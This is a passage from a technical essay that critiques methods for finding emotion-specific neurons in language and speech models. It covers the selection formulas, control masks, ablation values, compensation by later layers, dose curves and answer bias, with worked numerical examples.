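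Zhao and colleagues intend this, and describe large values as marking neurons that fire distinctively more or less often for the emotion. But masking the two kinds should have different effects. If the shared neuron enters the joy mask, zeroing it changes little on joyful texts, where it was already mostly inactive, and mainly reduces performance on anger and fear. Including such neurons weakens the effects on the diagonal of the matrix and strengthens those off it. It also makes steering less effective, since multiplying an activation that is near zero changes little. Using $P_e - \bar{P}$ without the absolute value would exclude these neurons.

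ConAct avoids this problem because it gives a margin of zero to a neuron that is silent for one emotion and equally active for all the others. However, its selection depends on which emotions are on the list. One of the speech collections lists frustration separately from anger. If the anger-only neuron also fired on 55% of frustrated tokens, its margin would shrink from 0.56 to 0.05 and it would probably drop out of the mask, even though the neuron itself was the same. ConAct also leaves out shared neurons by design, so small cross-effects are partly a result of the selection. They show that the model has some neurons it uses mainly for anger, but it may still process anger mostly with neurons it also uses for fear or disgust.

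In the speech experiments, MAD and ConAct masks did produce much clearer gaps than LAP and LAPE masks, broadly as these derivations predict.

### The missing minimum firing rate

The original method by Tang and colleagues counters LAPE's preference for rarely firing neurons by also requiring a minimum firing rate. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to have a firing probability above a threshold for at least one language. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model, or 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. Among the four invented neurons, this value excludes the one that rarely fires, and the anger-only neuron moves to the top.

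The threshold also determines which languages a neuron belongs to. A neuron counts as specific to every language for which it exceeds the threshold. Under the same rule, the shared neuron would go into the masks for both anger and fear. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages on average. This overlap may cause some of the cross-effects in the language matrix.

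The emotion studies adopted the entropy formula but either left the threshold unclear or omitted it. Lee and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and their description of the method gives no minimum rate. They mention "a certain threshold" in their results but do not give its value. The mask sizes suggest that they did apply a threshold. The six masks for the smaller Llama model contain 9,069 neurons in total, about twice 1% of the model's roughly 459,000, so the average selected neuron must belong to about two emotions. Zhao and colleagues do not state a minimum for LAPE either, saying only that they assign neurons to emotions by firing probability.

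The omission probably matters more for emotions than for languages. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters fires constantly on Chinese text and hardly ever on French. Angry and fearful texts in English share most of their words, so most neurons that fire often will fire at similar rates for each emotion, and the neurons with the lowest entropy will tend to be ones that rarely fire. LAPE's weak results on speech are therefore not good evidence against the method as Tang and colleagues designed it. The results might also mean that few neurons fire mainly for one emotion, in which case a threshold would not help.

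Zheng and colleagues print a version of the formula that differs in a more serious way. They divide the number of firings by the number of tokens, which gives $P_e$, and then compute the entropy directly from $P_e$ without rescaling the profile to sum to one:

$$H = -\sum_e P_e \log P_e$$

The term $-P \log P$ is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1, so the sum is small for neurons that almost never fire and for neurons that almost always fire. The rare neuron scores 0.02, the constant neuron 0.28, the anger-only neuron 1.00 and the shared neuron 1.60. A rule that keeps the lowest values would select the constant neuron before the anger-only neuron, even though the constant neuron carries practically no information about emotion. The resulting mask would include some neurons whose removal has no effect and others whose removal might damage performance in general.

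This may be an error in the printed formula. Zheng and colleagues say low entropy shows that responses are concentrated on specific emotions, which is true only of the rescaled version. If their code follows the formula as printed, the neurons they call emotion neurons may not be selective. That would be a simple explanation for why zeroing them did not lower accuracy on most emotions.

For their adaptive masks, which weaken neurons instead of zeroing them, Zheng and colleagues use a different score. They take the absolute difference between a neuron's average activation on target and non-target sentences, divide it by the neuron's average over all sentences, and keep the top 10%. Because the difference is absolute, this method, like MAD, can select neurons that stop firing on target sentences. Dividing by the average again lets neurons that rarely fire score high. If every firing has the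 same strength and the four emotions are equally common, the rare neuron scores 4 and the anger-only neuron about 3.1.

### Scoring neurons by what they add

A barely open gate adds as much to a firing count as a wide-open one, although strong firings seem to matter far more. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that held for all models, most of the firings behind a LAP or MAD score would barely affect the output. But they tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward neurons on each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that ordinary models need more of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,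 so well over half of the activations could still be set to zero.

Selecting neurons by how strongly they fire, rather than how often, has its own problems. When Tang and colleagues applied their entropy method to average activation values instead of firing probabilities, the masks interfered more with other languages. Activation strength also doesn't show what a neuron does when it fires, so Wang and colleagues score each neuron by how far it pushes the residual stream towards an emotion.

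Selecting the neurons first requires a direction for each emotion. The model responds to every event description in each of the six emotions, and the residual stream is recorded at the last token of the input, just before the response begins. Subtracting the average of an event's six vectors from each of them removes most of what they share, including the content of the event. Averaging the results over all events gives one vector per emotion. Subtracting the overall mean and scaling to length one then gives a direction $d_e$ for each emotion in each layer.

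The alignment of neuron $i$ with the emotion is the dot product of its output vector $v_i$ with this direction. Multiplying by the neuron's activation $m_i$ gives its contribution:

$$c_{i,e} = m_i \,(v_i \cdot d_e)$$

Wang and colleagues average the contribution over the successful responses and select the same number of top-ranked neurons in every layer.

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the direction that favours "anger" over "sadness" is (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and an output vector of (1, 0), so it contributes 3 × 0.71 = 2.13. Neuron 2 contributes 1 × (−0.71) = −0.71, and neuron 3 contributes 2 × 0 = 0 because it supports both answers equally. All three neurons are active, so a firing count for this token would treat them alike. The contributions match the ablation results, in which zeroing neuron 1 reduced the lead of "anger", zeroing neuron 2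 increased it and zeroing neuron 3 left it unchanged.

Contribution also has the correct sign even when a gated neuron's activation is negative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" by subtracting its output vector. Zhao and colleagues' count would show that the neuron's gate is open, but not whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the name. Its contribution is positive because both its activation and its alignment are negative.

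The score covers only a neuron's direct push within one layer, so it misses a neuron that detects anger early and passes the information on along another direction. It also doesn't compare emotions, so a neuron that is strongly active on every text gets a high score if its output vector points towards anger, even though its activity carries no information about the text. Removing such a neuron would bias the model's answers away from anger on every text. Finally, because the score favours neurons that push along $d_e$, ablating them is almost certain to cause a drop along $d_e$, which is a problem for the expression experiments.

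The selection also depends on which tokens are counted. Zhao and colleagues count firings over all tokens of a clip except padding and special markers. A neuron that fires only at one decisive token out of 200 therefore gets a firing probability of 0.005, and MAD and ConAct will not select it. Wang and colleagues use only the last token before the model responds, so they may miss neurons that were active only earlier in the text.

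### Selecting from correct answers

Both groups collect activations only from examples on which the model succeeded. This excludes few of Wang and colleagues' examples, since their model expressed the requested emotion in 98.85% of cases. In speech recognition, it excludes a large part of the data. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of Zhao and colleagues' models, answered 48.4% of the test clips from the IEMOCAP collection correctly. Only a little over 200 joyful clips in that collection were answered correctly, so Zhao and colleagues limited every emotion to 200 clips.

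The researchers filter out examples the model gets wrong because, on those examples, the model may have processed the clip incorrectly or failed to follow the instruction, and its activations would make the emotion's profile less distinct. The filter is also useful because masking can lower accuracy only on examples the model got right beforehand.

The drawback is that on correctly answered examples the speaker's emotion and the model's answer are always the same. Suppose a model is given 100 angry clips, answering "anger" to 60 and "sadness" to 40, and 100 sad clips, answering "sadness" to 80 and "anger" to 20. One neuron responds to angry voices whatever the model answers, and another is active whenever the model is about to answer "anger", regardless of the voice. Both are active on the 60 correctly answered angry clips and inactive on the 80 correctly answered sad clips, so these clips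 can't be used to distinguish the two neurons.

| Clips used for selection | Voice neuron, angry clips | Voice neuron, sad clips | Answer neuron, angry clips | Answer neuron, sad clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The voice neuron and the answer neuron fire in opposite ways on clips the model answers wrongly, but they fire identically on clips it answers correctly, so any of the four firing-based selectors would give them the same score on the correct clips. Masking the voice neuron would remove evidence about the speaker, while masking the answer neuron would mostly make the model answer "anger" less often. Researchers could check which kind of neuron was selected by scoring the selected neurons again on wrongly answered clips, once grouped by the speaker's emotion and once by the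 model's answer.

The filter also favours easy examples. If a model recognises anger mainly when people shout, most of the angry clips it answers correctly will contain shouting, and the mask may be specific to loud anger.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

All these selectors choose individual neurons to remove, which is a doubtful approach if many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

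If superposition is common, an anger mask also removes parts of many other features. The side effects should be small and scattered, and grow with the size of the mask. They might appear in grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of geography, which have no obvious connection to emotion. A matrix with only emotion columns would not show most of them.

Several pieces of work from late 2026 dispute this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples and that design flaws in early image models caused much of the confusion. Shone and Dunlap, at the AI company Anthropic, offer more direct evidence. They judged neurons by what they add to the output instead of by what makes them fire, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example,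 one neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases.

On this view, a mask should have fewer side effects, and one could predict them from the output vectors. Removing the "John" neuron should affect facts about people and things called John, and little else. A neuron that adds something like "anger" to the residual stream might do so for an insult, a definition of "rage" and a story about a furious king. Masking it could impair the model's handling of all three, even when the task doesn't require recognising an emotion. An experimenter could compare the two views by applying an anger mask during unrelated tasks and during tasks that need the concept of anger but not emotion recognition.

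Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have one dominant function. They point out that this result can depend on what one counts as a single concept. A neuron that fires for anger and disgust has two functions if those are the categories, but only one if the concept is hostility. If the neuron does represent hostility, a mask containing it would lower accuracy on both emotions for the same reason, and its effect on disgust would not be an accident of how the network stores concepts.

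These findings support masks chosen by output more than masks chosen by firing. A neuron can fire mostly on angry texts but promote something unrelated to anger, such as a punctuation mark common in heated messages. LAP, LAPE, MAD and ConAct don't use the output vector, so they cannot exclude such a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The equivalent for emotions would be to keep only neurons that have a high ConAct score and whose output also pushes towards the emotion.

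## Control masks and ablation values

In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a mask of 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons contains about 2,300 neurons. Removing that many could lower accuracy on anger even if none of them were related to anger. Experimenters therefore compare the anger mask with other masks and test the masked model on other tasks. They also have to choose a value to replace each masked activation, and a poor choice can itself impair the model.

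### Random masks of equal size

The simplest control is a mask of the same size with randomly chosen neurons. Zhao and colleagues draw these neurons uniformly from all the feed-forward neurons in the part of the model that produces its answers, and average the results of five draws. The random masks had little effect in the speech and face experiments, so masking 0.5% of the neurons cannot by itself explain why the emotion masks lowered accuracy.

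A harmless random mask does not show that a damaging mask is specific to an emotion, because most neurons matter little. Suppose that a model has 100,000 neurons, that removing any one of 1,000 important neurons lowers accuracy by 0.02 points on every task, and that removing any of the others has no effect. A random mask of 500 neurons would contain about five important ones and lower accuracy by about 0.1 points. A mask chosen by a method that favours strongly active neurons might contain 400 important ones and lower accuracy by 8 points. The second mask would do far more damage, but neither mask has any connection to emotion. Drawing more random masks would not help, because nearly all of them would contain between one and ten important neurons.

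*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) shows both the appeal and the weakness of this control. The study gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and classed units that responded more strongly to the sentences as language-selective. The units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons, so zeroing one removes everything earlier layers have added to it. In Gemma-2B, which has about 37,000 units, zeroing 46 language-selective units cut the average score on three language benchmarks from 69.70 to 45.43, while zeroing 46 random units left it at 69.54. With 1% of its units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" if the units were language-selective, and with "jumps over the lazy dog" if they were random.

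Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another possible explanation for these results. A few outlier units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. If the selected units included some of these outliers, zeroing them would severely damage the model's language whether or not they process language, and small random sets would usually miss them. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference in a unit's activation between sentences and non-words by the standard error of that difference. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so size alone does not raise its rank. Outliers could still rank highly for other reasons, and comparison with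 a uniform random mask cannot rule that out.

The control is more informative when the random mask lowers performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that respond to demanding reasoning. Zeroing these units in Qwen2.5-3B lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 48.80% to 39.82%, while zeroing random units lowered it to 39.36%. Without the control, the first drop might have been taken as evidence of a reasoning network.

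### Matched random masks

A matched random mask replaces each selected neuron with a randomly chosen one that is similar except in its response to emotion. To build one for anger, the experimenter groups all neurons by layer, firing rate and size of output. For each neuron in the anger mask, the experimenter then randomly draws one from the same group, excluding neurons in any emotion mask.

Matching control masks to the anger mask by layer tests whether the anger mask does damage only because of which layers its neurons are in. The masks of Zhao and colleagues cluster in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of models with 28 layers, whereas a uniform random mask spreads over all of them. Removing neurons from layer 0 may be especially harmful because every later layer depends on its output. Zhao and colleagues left out layer matching to save work, after pilot checks in which layer-matched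 masks had similar effects. Layer is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

Firing rate matters because zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. If the neurons in the anger mask fire on 60% of tokens and those in the random mask on 5%, zeroing changes activations in the anger mask twelve times as often.

Neurons that fire equally often can still differ in how much they add to the residual stream. The size of a neuron's contribution is its activation, ignoring the sign, times the length of its output vector:

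$$|m_i| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, these sizes are 3, 1 and 2.83. Neuron 3 is a good control for neuron 1 because it contributes almost as much. Neuron 2 would be a poor control because it contributes only a third as much. Zeroing neuron 1 flips the answer from anger to sadness, but zeroing neuron 3 does not, so the flip depends on what neuron 1 contributes and not just on how much.

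The experimenter also has to choose which texts to match on. An anger neuron that matches its control on average will still be more active than the control on angry texts, so the anger mask removes more activation on those texts. Matching on angry texts alone is stricter, because it pairs the anger neuron with one that contributes just as much to angry texts but is just as active on sad and joyful texts as on angry ones.

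### Masks selected for something else

The masks for other emotions (the other rows of the matrix) are better controls than uniform random masks. They have the same size and come from the same selector, so they tend to contain similar kinds of neurons. If ablating the anger mask lowers performance on anger and ablating the fear mask does not, the selector's general bias toward certain kinds of neurons cannot explain the difference. But this comparison is too strict for emotions that share neurons, and it cannot reveal a problem shared by all the masks.

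A shuffled-label mask tests for such a common problem. The experimenter randomly reassigns the emotion labels among the clips, runs the selector again and masks the neurons it returns. Labels have to move between whole clips, because tokens from the same clip share a speaker and a topic. The selector returns its top 0.5% even when there is nothing to find, and chance favours certain neurons. To see which, treat each of 200 clips as one observation. For a neuron that is active in half of all clips, the measured rate has a standard error of

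$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points,}$$

while for a neuron that is active in 1% of clips it is only 0.7 points. With shuffled labels, selectors that compare firing rates, such as MAD and ConAct, will therefore mostly pick neurons that fire about half the time. If removing these neurons lowers accuracy on anger as much as the real anger mask does, the damage comes from the kind of neuron the selector favours.

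Han and colleagues used a related test in their study of 46 tasks. The neurons that mattered most for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks belonged to the same domain and by 3.0% when they did not. Randomly reassigning the domain labels 10,000 times gave a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference. Because the labels are shuffled after the neurons have been selected, the test shows that the grouping is not accidental but cannot detect bias in the selection. The researchers also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Language tasks separated from all the others in GPT-2, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another, even though GPT-2 can represent the vocabulary typical of each. Vocabulary alone therefore does not seem to explain the pattern in the larger models.

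Another control selects neurons for a category that is independent of emotion, such as whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Loudness would be a bad choice, since angry people often shout. This control rules out the explanation that removing any set of selective neurons harms emotion recognition. The mask should lower accuracy on its own category, because a mask with no effect anywhere is no better a control than a uniform random one.

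In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared units selected for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, with random units and with units selected for mathematics. They selected the theory-of-mind units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and the mathematics units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. In 11 language models, zeroing the top 1% of theory-of-mind units did not lower accuracy on three theory-of-mind tests significantly more than zeroing random units, which they drew 15 times per model. Zeroing the mathematics units lowered accuracy on all three tests more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did.

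They also zeroed the units with the lowest responses, which did significantly more damage on a mathematics benchmark than zeroing either the top units or random ones. One possible reason for this unexpected result is that residual stream coordinates can be negative, so the lowest values may be large negative numbers rather than small ones. Matching by size would help here too.

### Control tasks

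Control masks test whether other neurons are as important for recognising anger as the anger neurons are, and control tasks test whether the anger neurons are equally important for other tasks.

Next-token loss on neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles, is a sensitive measure of general damage. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities fell by about 10%. Because every token counts, the loss can reveal damage too small to change any answers. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing two features, which are learned combinations of activations, affected the loss on text in their own language much more than on text in other languages. Similarly, a mask that affects only anger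 should hardly change the loss on neutral text.

Averaging over all tokens can hide the loss of an ability, since a model may still predict encyclopedia text well when it can no longer follow an instruction to reply with only a number. General knowledge questions with numbered options test for this. If accuracy on them stays the same, the masked model can still read a question, compare the options and give a valid answer.

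The closest control is to have the model classify the same examples in the same format, but by something other than emotion. For instance, the model is given the same angry clip and five numbered options, but has to identify the topic of the conversation. It should fail both questions if it can no longer make out the clip, but only the emotion question if it has lost just the ability to recognise anger. If topic accuracy falls for angry clips but not for others, the mask has disrupted the processing of angry speech more broadly.

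Control tasks should be about as hard as the emotion task. Zhao and colleagues' speech models identify the correct emotion in only 45% to 65% of clips. If such a model answers 95% of the knowledge questions correctly, and scores the right answers far above the wrong ones, mild general damage could lower its accuracy only on the emotion task.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind. Without its language units, a model cannot process its input, so it fails every task given in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but this experiment could not reveal a similar separation in a model. Han and colleagues did find such a separation. Ablating their language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. They ablated a smaller share of the units, chose them by their influence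 on the answer, and worked with feed-forward neurons instead of the residual stream. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. They also replaced activations with values from another input instead of zero.

### Zero, mean, swap or attenuation

Replacing activation $m_i$ with $m_i'$ changes the residual stream by $(m_i' - m_i)\,v_i$. The effect of a mask therefore depends on the substitute values as well as on which neurons it selects.

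Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on angry texts and 2 on fearful, sad and neutral texts. If the four kinds are equally common, its mean activation is 2.5. The table gives the new activation, with the change in brackets.

| Substitute | Formula | Angry text (normally 4) | Sad text (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $m_i' = 0$ | 0 (−4) | 0 (−2) |
| The neuron's own mean | $m_i' = \bar{m}_i$ | 2.5 (−1.5) | 2.5 (+0.5) |
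| Value from a neutral text $x'$ | $m_i' = m_i(x')$ | 2 (−2) | 2 (0) |
| Attenuation, α = 0.5 | $m_i' = (1-\alpha)\,m_i$ | 2 (−2) | 1 (−1) |

Only the difference between 4 and 2 carries information about anger. Zeroing the neuron removes that difference, but also the 2 that it contributes to every text. During training, later layers never received input without this contribution, so they may work poorly without it. In that case, the mask also harms performance on sad texts, and the neuron looks less specific to anger than it is.

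This problem is smaller for masks of selective neurons than for the residual-stream coordinates that AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed. Those coordinates are rarely zero, whereas many gated neurons are close to zero most of the time. For example, the invented anger-only neuron from the previous section fires on only 4% of the tokens in texts about other emotions, so zeroing it there mostly leaves it in its usual state. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zeros, means and swapped values, which suggests that the choice of ablation value did not matter much for their masks.

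Replacing a neuron's activation with its own mean preserves its usual contribution and removes only the variation. The mean depends on the texts used to compute it. If half of them were angry, the mean would be 3 instead of 2.5, and the mask would push sad texts further towards anger. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes, for example if the neuron is always at 0 or 10. In a gated neuron, the experimenter has to average the product of the two factors, because replacing only the gate with its mean would still let the other factor vary.

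Zheng and colleagues use the term "mean" for something else. They replace a masked activation with the average of all the unmasked neurons in the same layer:

$$m_i' = \frac{1}{N-M}\sum_{k \notin S} m_k$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $S$ is the set of $M$ masked neurons. This value has no connection to the neuron's own normal range. If the other neurons average 0.1, a neuron that is normally at 4 drops almost to zero, while a neuron that is normally off rises to 0.1 on every text. The gains in accuracy that they report with this method are therefore not evidence about ordinary mean ablation.

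A value from another input keeps the neuron within its normal range, but the result depends on which input the experimenter picks, so one swap is not enough. The study of the Hydra effect below used 15 alternative prompts for this reason. Values from a neutral text remove evidence for anger, while values from a sad text may also add evidence for sadness. Han and colleagues swap in values from a version of the problem with a different correct answer, so their masks can lower accuracy by adding wrong information as well as by removing right information. The sizes of their effects are therefore not directly comparable with those from zeroing.

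Attenuation weakens the neurons without switching them off. In the table, halving leaves a difference of 1 between angry and sad texts, so the neuron still carries some information about anger. Zheng and colleagues attenuate each neuron in proportion to how strongly it is activated:

$$m_i' = m_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{A_i}{A_i^{\max}}\right)$$

With α = 0.5 and a neuron at 80% of its maximum, the activation shrinks to 60% of its normal value. Zheng and colleagues tune the method on a separate development set. If masking does not lower accuracy there, they raise α and the threshold for selecting neurons, and try again. The resulting masks lowered accuracy on the test set for every emotion, so the damage carries over to new texts. But the procedure searches for settings that cause damage, so finding some is weak evidence that the neurons are special. They compare these masks with zeroing and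 mean substitution. A random mask of the same size, tuned in the same way, would be a fairer comparison.

### Compensation by later layers

A mask can have little effect even when the model normally uses the masked neurons. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that later layers can make up for part of a loss (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with values from other prompts and measured how much the score fell.

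For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they rely on. In one example, replacing the output of the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so training with missing parts cannot explain the effect. By 2024, other papers had also reported such self-repair in attention layers, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

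McGrath and colleagues also noticed that some feed-forward blocks normally cancel part of what an attention block has written, and cancel less when that block writes less. When the attention block is removed, this can look like a backup compensating for it, although nothing has replaced the block. Suppose the attention block adds 10 to an answer's score and a later block subtracts 4. Removing the attention block also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6, which was the block's net contribution. If instead a backup adds 4 only when the attention block is missing, the score also falls by 6, but the block contributed the full 10 in the intact model.

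This kind of cancellation also occurs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if two such vectors have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. A mask that weakens one layer's output will therefore usually also weaken the next layer's correction.

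The normalisation step before a model's final output can also offset a loss. It divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. In the three-neuron layer, setting neuron 3, which favours neither answer, to zero changes the stream from (6, 4) to (4, 2). Anger leads by 2 in both cases, but after normalisation its lead is 0.39 without the mask and 0.63 with it, so the mask makes the model more confident.

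These effects make a null result ambiguous. Suppose a set of neurons adds 3 to the lead of "anger" over "sadness", and the lead is 2. Without compensation, masking them would turn the lead into −1 and change the answer. If later layers add 2.5 in response, the lead is 1.5 and the answer stays the same. Accuracy would then be unchanged, as it would be if the neurons had contributed nothing or if other neurons had carried the same information all along.

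Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would at least reveal the small drop from 2 to 1.5. The experimenter can also prevent later layers from compensating by holding them at their normal activations while applying the mask, or can mask the suspected backups too. Emotions may differ in how many backups they have. If fear has one and anger has none, an anger mask could lower accuracy by 14 points and a fear mask by 2, even though the model normally relies on both sets of neurons equally.

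Compensation by other neurons may not explain every null result. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of whole attention blocks, while an emotion mask removes a small share of feed-forward neurons, so the amount of compensation may be quite different. Without measuring compensation directly, researchers could use it to explain away any failed prediction.

### Dose curves

A dose curve shows how the effect changes with the size of the mask. The experimenter ranks the neurons once, masks the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2% and so on, and plots the self-effect and the average cross-effect at each size. If the top neurons are specific to anger, accuracy on anger should fall first, while accuracy on other emotions changes little until the mask becomes large. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for speech. Larger masks strengthened the self-effects but also reduced accuracy more on other emotions,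 so the researchers chose 0.5% as a compromise. Han and colleagues found the same separation between domains with masks from 0.05% to 5%. This consistency makes it less likely that the result depends on a lucky choice of size.

The control masks need a dose curve too. The scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues report for each model give these average changes on the three language benchmarks:

| Units zeroed | 0.125% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
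|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-selective, ten models | −12.3 | −17.5 | −25.5 | −28.5 |
| Random, ten models | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Random, Gemma-2B only | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −9.5 |

The curve for language-selective units is steep at first, then flattens, probably because badly damaged models have little performance left to lose. Comparing masks on the flat part of a curve can hide real differences between them. Random masks look harmless in Gemma-2B up to 0.5%, but at 1% the score drops by 9.5 points, which a study testing only 0.5% would have missed. One or more of the three random draws may have included an outlier, or the model may tolerate only a certain amount of damage.

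Dose curves can also expose redundancy. If ablating either half of a mask alone has no effect but ablating both does a lot of damage, each half can probably compensate for the loss of the other. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Removing several French features together raised the loss on French text by more than expected from their separate effects, with no such extra effect on other languages.

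### Rescue tests

In a rescue test, the experimenter masks neurons and then restores their activations to see whether performance recovers. Restoring all the original values proves nothing, because it recreates the unmasked model. The test is informative if the values come from a different text. Suppose an anger mask makes a model misclassify an angry complaint about a late train. The experimenter inserts the values that the masked neurons had on an angry message about a broken phone and, in a separate run, the values they had on a sad message. If only the angry values restore the answer "anger", the neurons carry information about anger that does not depend on the topic. If both work equally well, the mask probably hurt performance by forcing the neurons to an unusual value. Activations differ from token to token, so each message must have the same number of tokens as the complaint, or the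 experimenter must use averages.

A more demanding version replaces activations everywhere except in the neurons under test. Hanna and colleagues use this approach for circuits, which are sets of connections between model components. They run the model on one input, replace everything outside the circuit with values from an input that has a different answer, and calculate the share of performance that survives:

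$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the correct answer in the intact model, $m_\emptyset$ is its lead when all values come from the other input, and $m_C$ is its lead when only the circuit keeps its original values. If these are 4, −2 and 3, then $F$ = 5/6, or 83%, just short of the 85% that Hanna and colleagues require. An emotion mask of 0.5% of the neurons is unlikely to reach this level, because the model needs many other components to read the text and produce an answer. A realistic standard is that the anger neurons restore much more of the lead than a matched random mask of the same size.

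### Expected results for a specific anger mask

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Result if the effect is specific |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random mask | Removing any neurons of this number lowers accuracy | Almost no change |
| Matched random mask | The neurons matter because of their layer, firing rate or size of output | Much less damage to anger than under the anger mask |
| Masks for other emotions | The selector picks neurons that matter for every emotion | Anger falls most under its own mask |
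| Shuffled-label mask | The selector favours a kind of neuron that is harmful to remove | No extra damage to anger |
| Mask for a non-emotional category | Removing any selective neurons harms emotion recognition | Its own category suffers, anger does not |
| Next-token loss on neutral text | The mask damages language processing in general | Almost no change |
| General knowledge questions | The model can no longer read questions or choose an option | Accuracy stays the same |
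| Non-emotional question about the same examples | The model can no longer process the text or clip | Accuracy stays the same |
| Several ablation values | The damage comes from an unusual activation | The same pattern with zeros, means and swapped values |
| Holding later layers fixed or masking backups | A null result means that the model does not use the neurons | A hidden effect on anger appears |
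| Dose curve | The result depends on one mask size | Anger falls at sizes that spare other emotions |
| Rescue from another text | Any normal activation would restore the answer | Values from an angry text restore "anger", values from a sad text do not |

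## Answer bias and sampling error

Random masks and unrelated tasks can show that an anger mask does not damage the model in general, but not whether the model has become worse at recognising anger or only less likely to answer "anger" for any input. Differences between emotions can also arise by chance, because the speech and face studies test each emotion on only 150 to 500 examples.

### A mask that only makes the model reluctant

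Suppose a model classifies 100 angry, 100 fearful and 100 joyful texts. A mask lowers the model's score for the answer "anger" on every text and changes nothing else.

| Texts | "anger", no mask | "fear", no mask | "joy", no mask | "anger", mask | "fear", mask | "joy", mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 26 | 14 |
| Fearful | 24 | 68 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Joyful | 16 | 4 | 80 | 5 | 6 | 89 |

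Accuracy on anger falls by 20 points. Accuracy on fear rises by 12 and on joy by 9, because the model now mistakes fewer of these texts for angry ones. Overall, the model gets 229 of the 300 texts right, one more than before, yet the self-cross gap of −20 − 10.5 = −30.5 looks like strong evidence for anger neurons.

Accuracy on angry texts cannot reveal answer bias, because it ignores the model's answers to all other texts. A model that answered "anger" to every text would score 100% on angry texts without recognising any emotion. Measuring steering by accuracy on the target emotion has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues describe amplified neurons as biasing predictions towards the target emotion, and such a bias raises accuracy on that emotion even if the model recognises it no better.

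### False alarms, sensitivity and criterion

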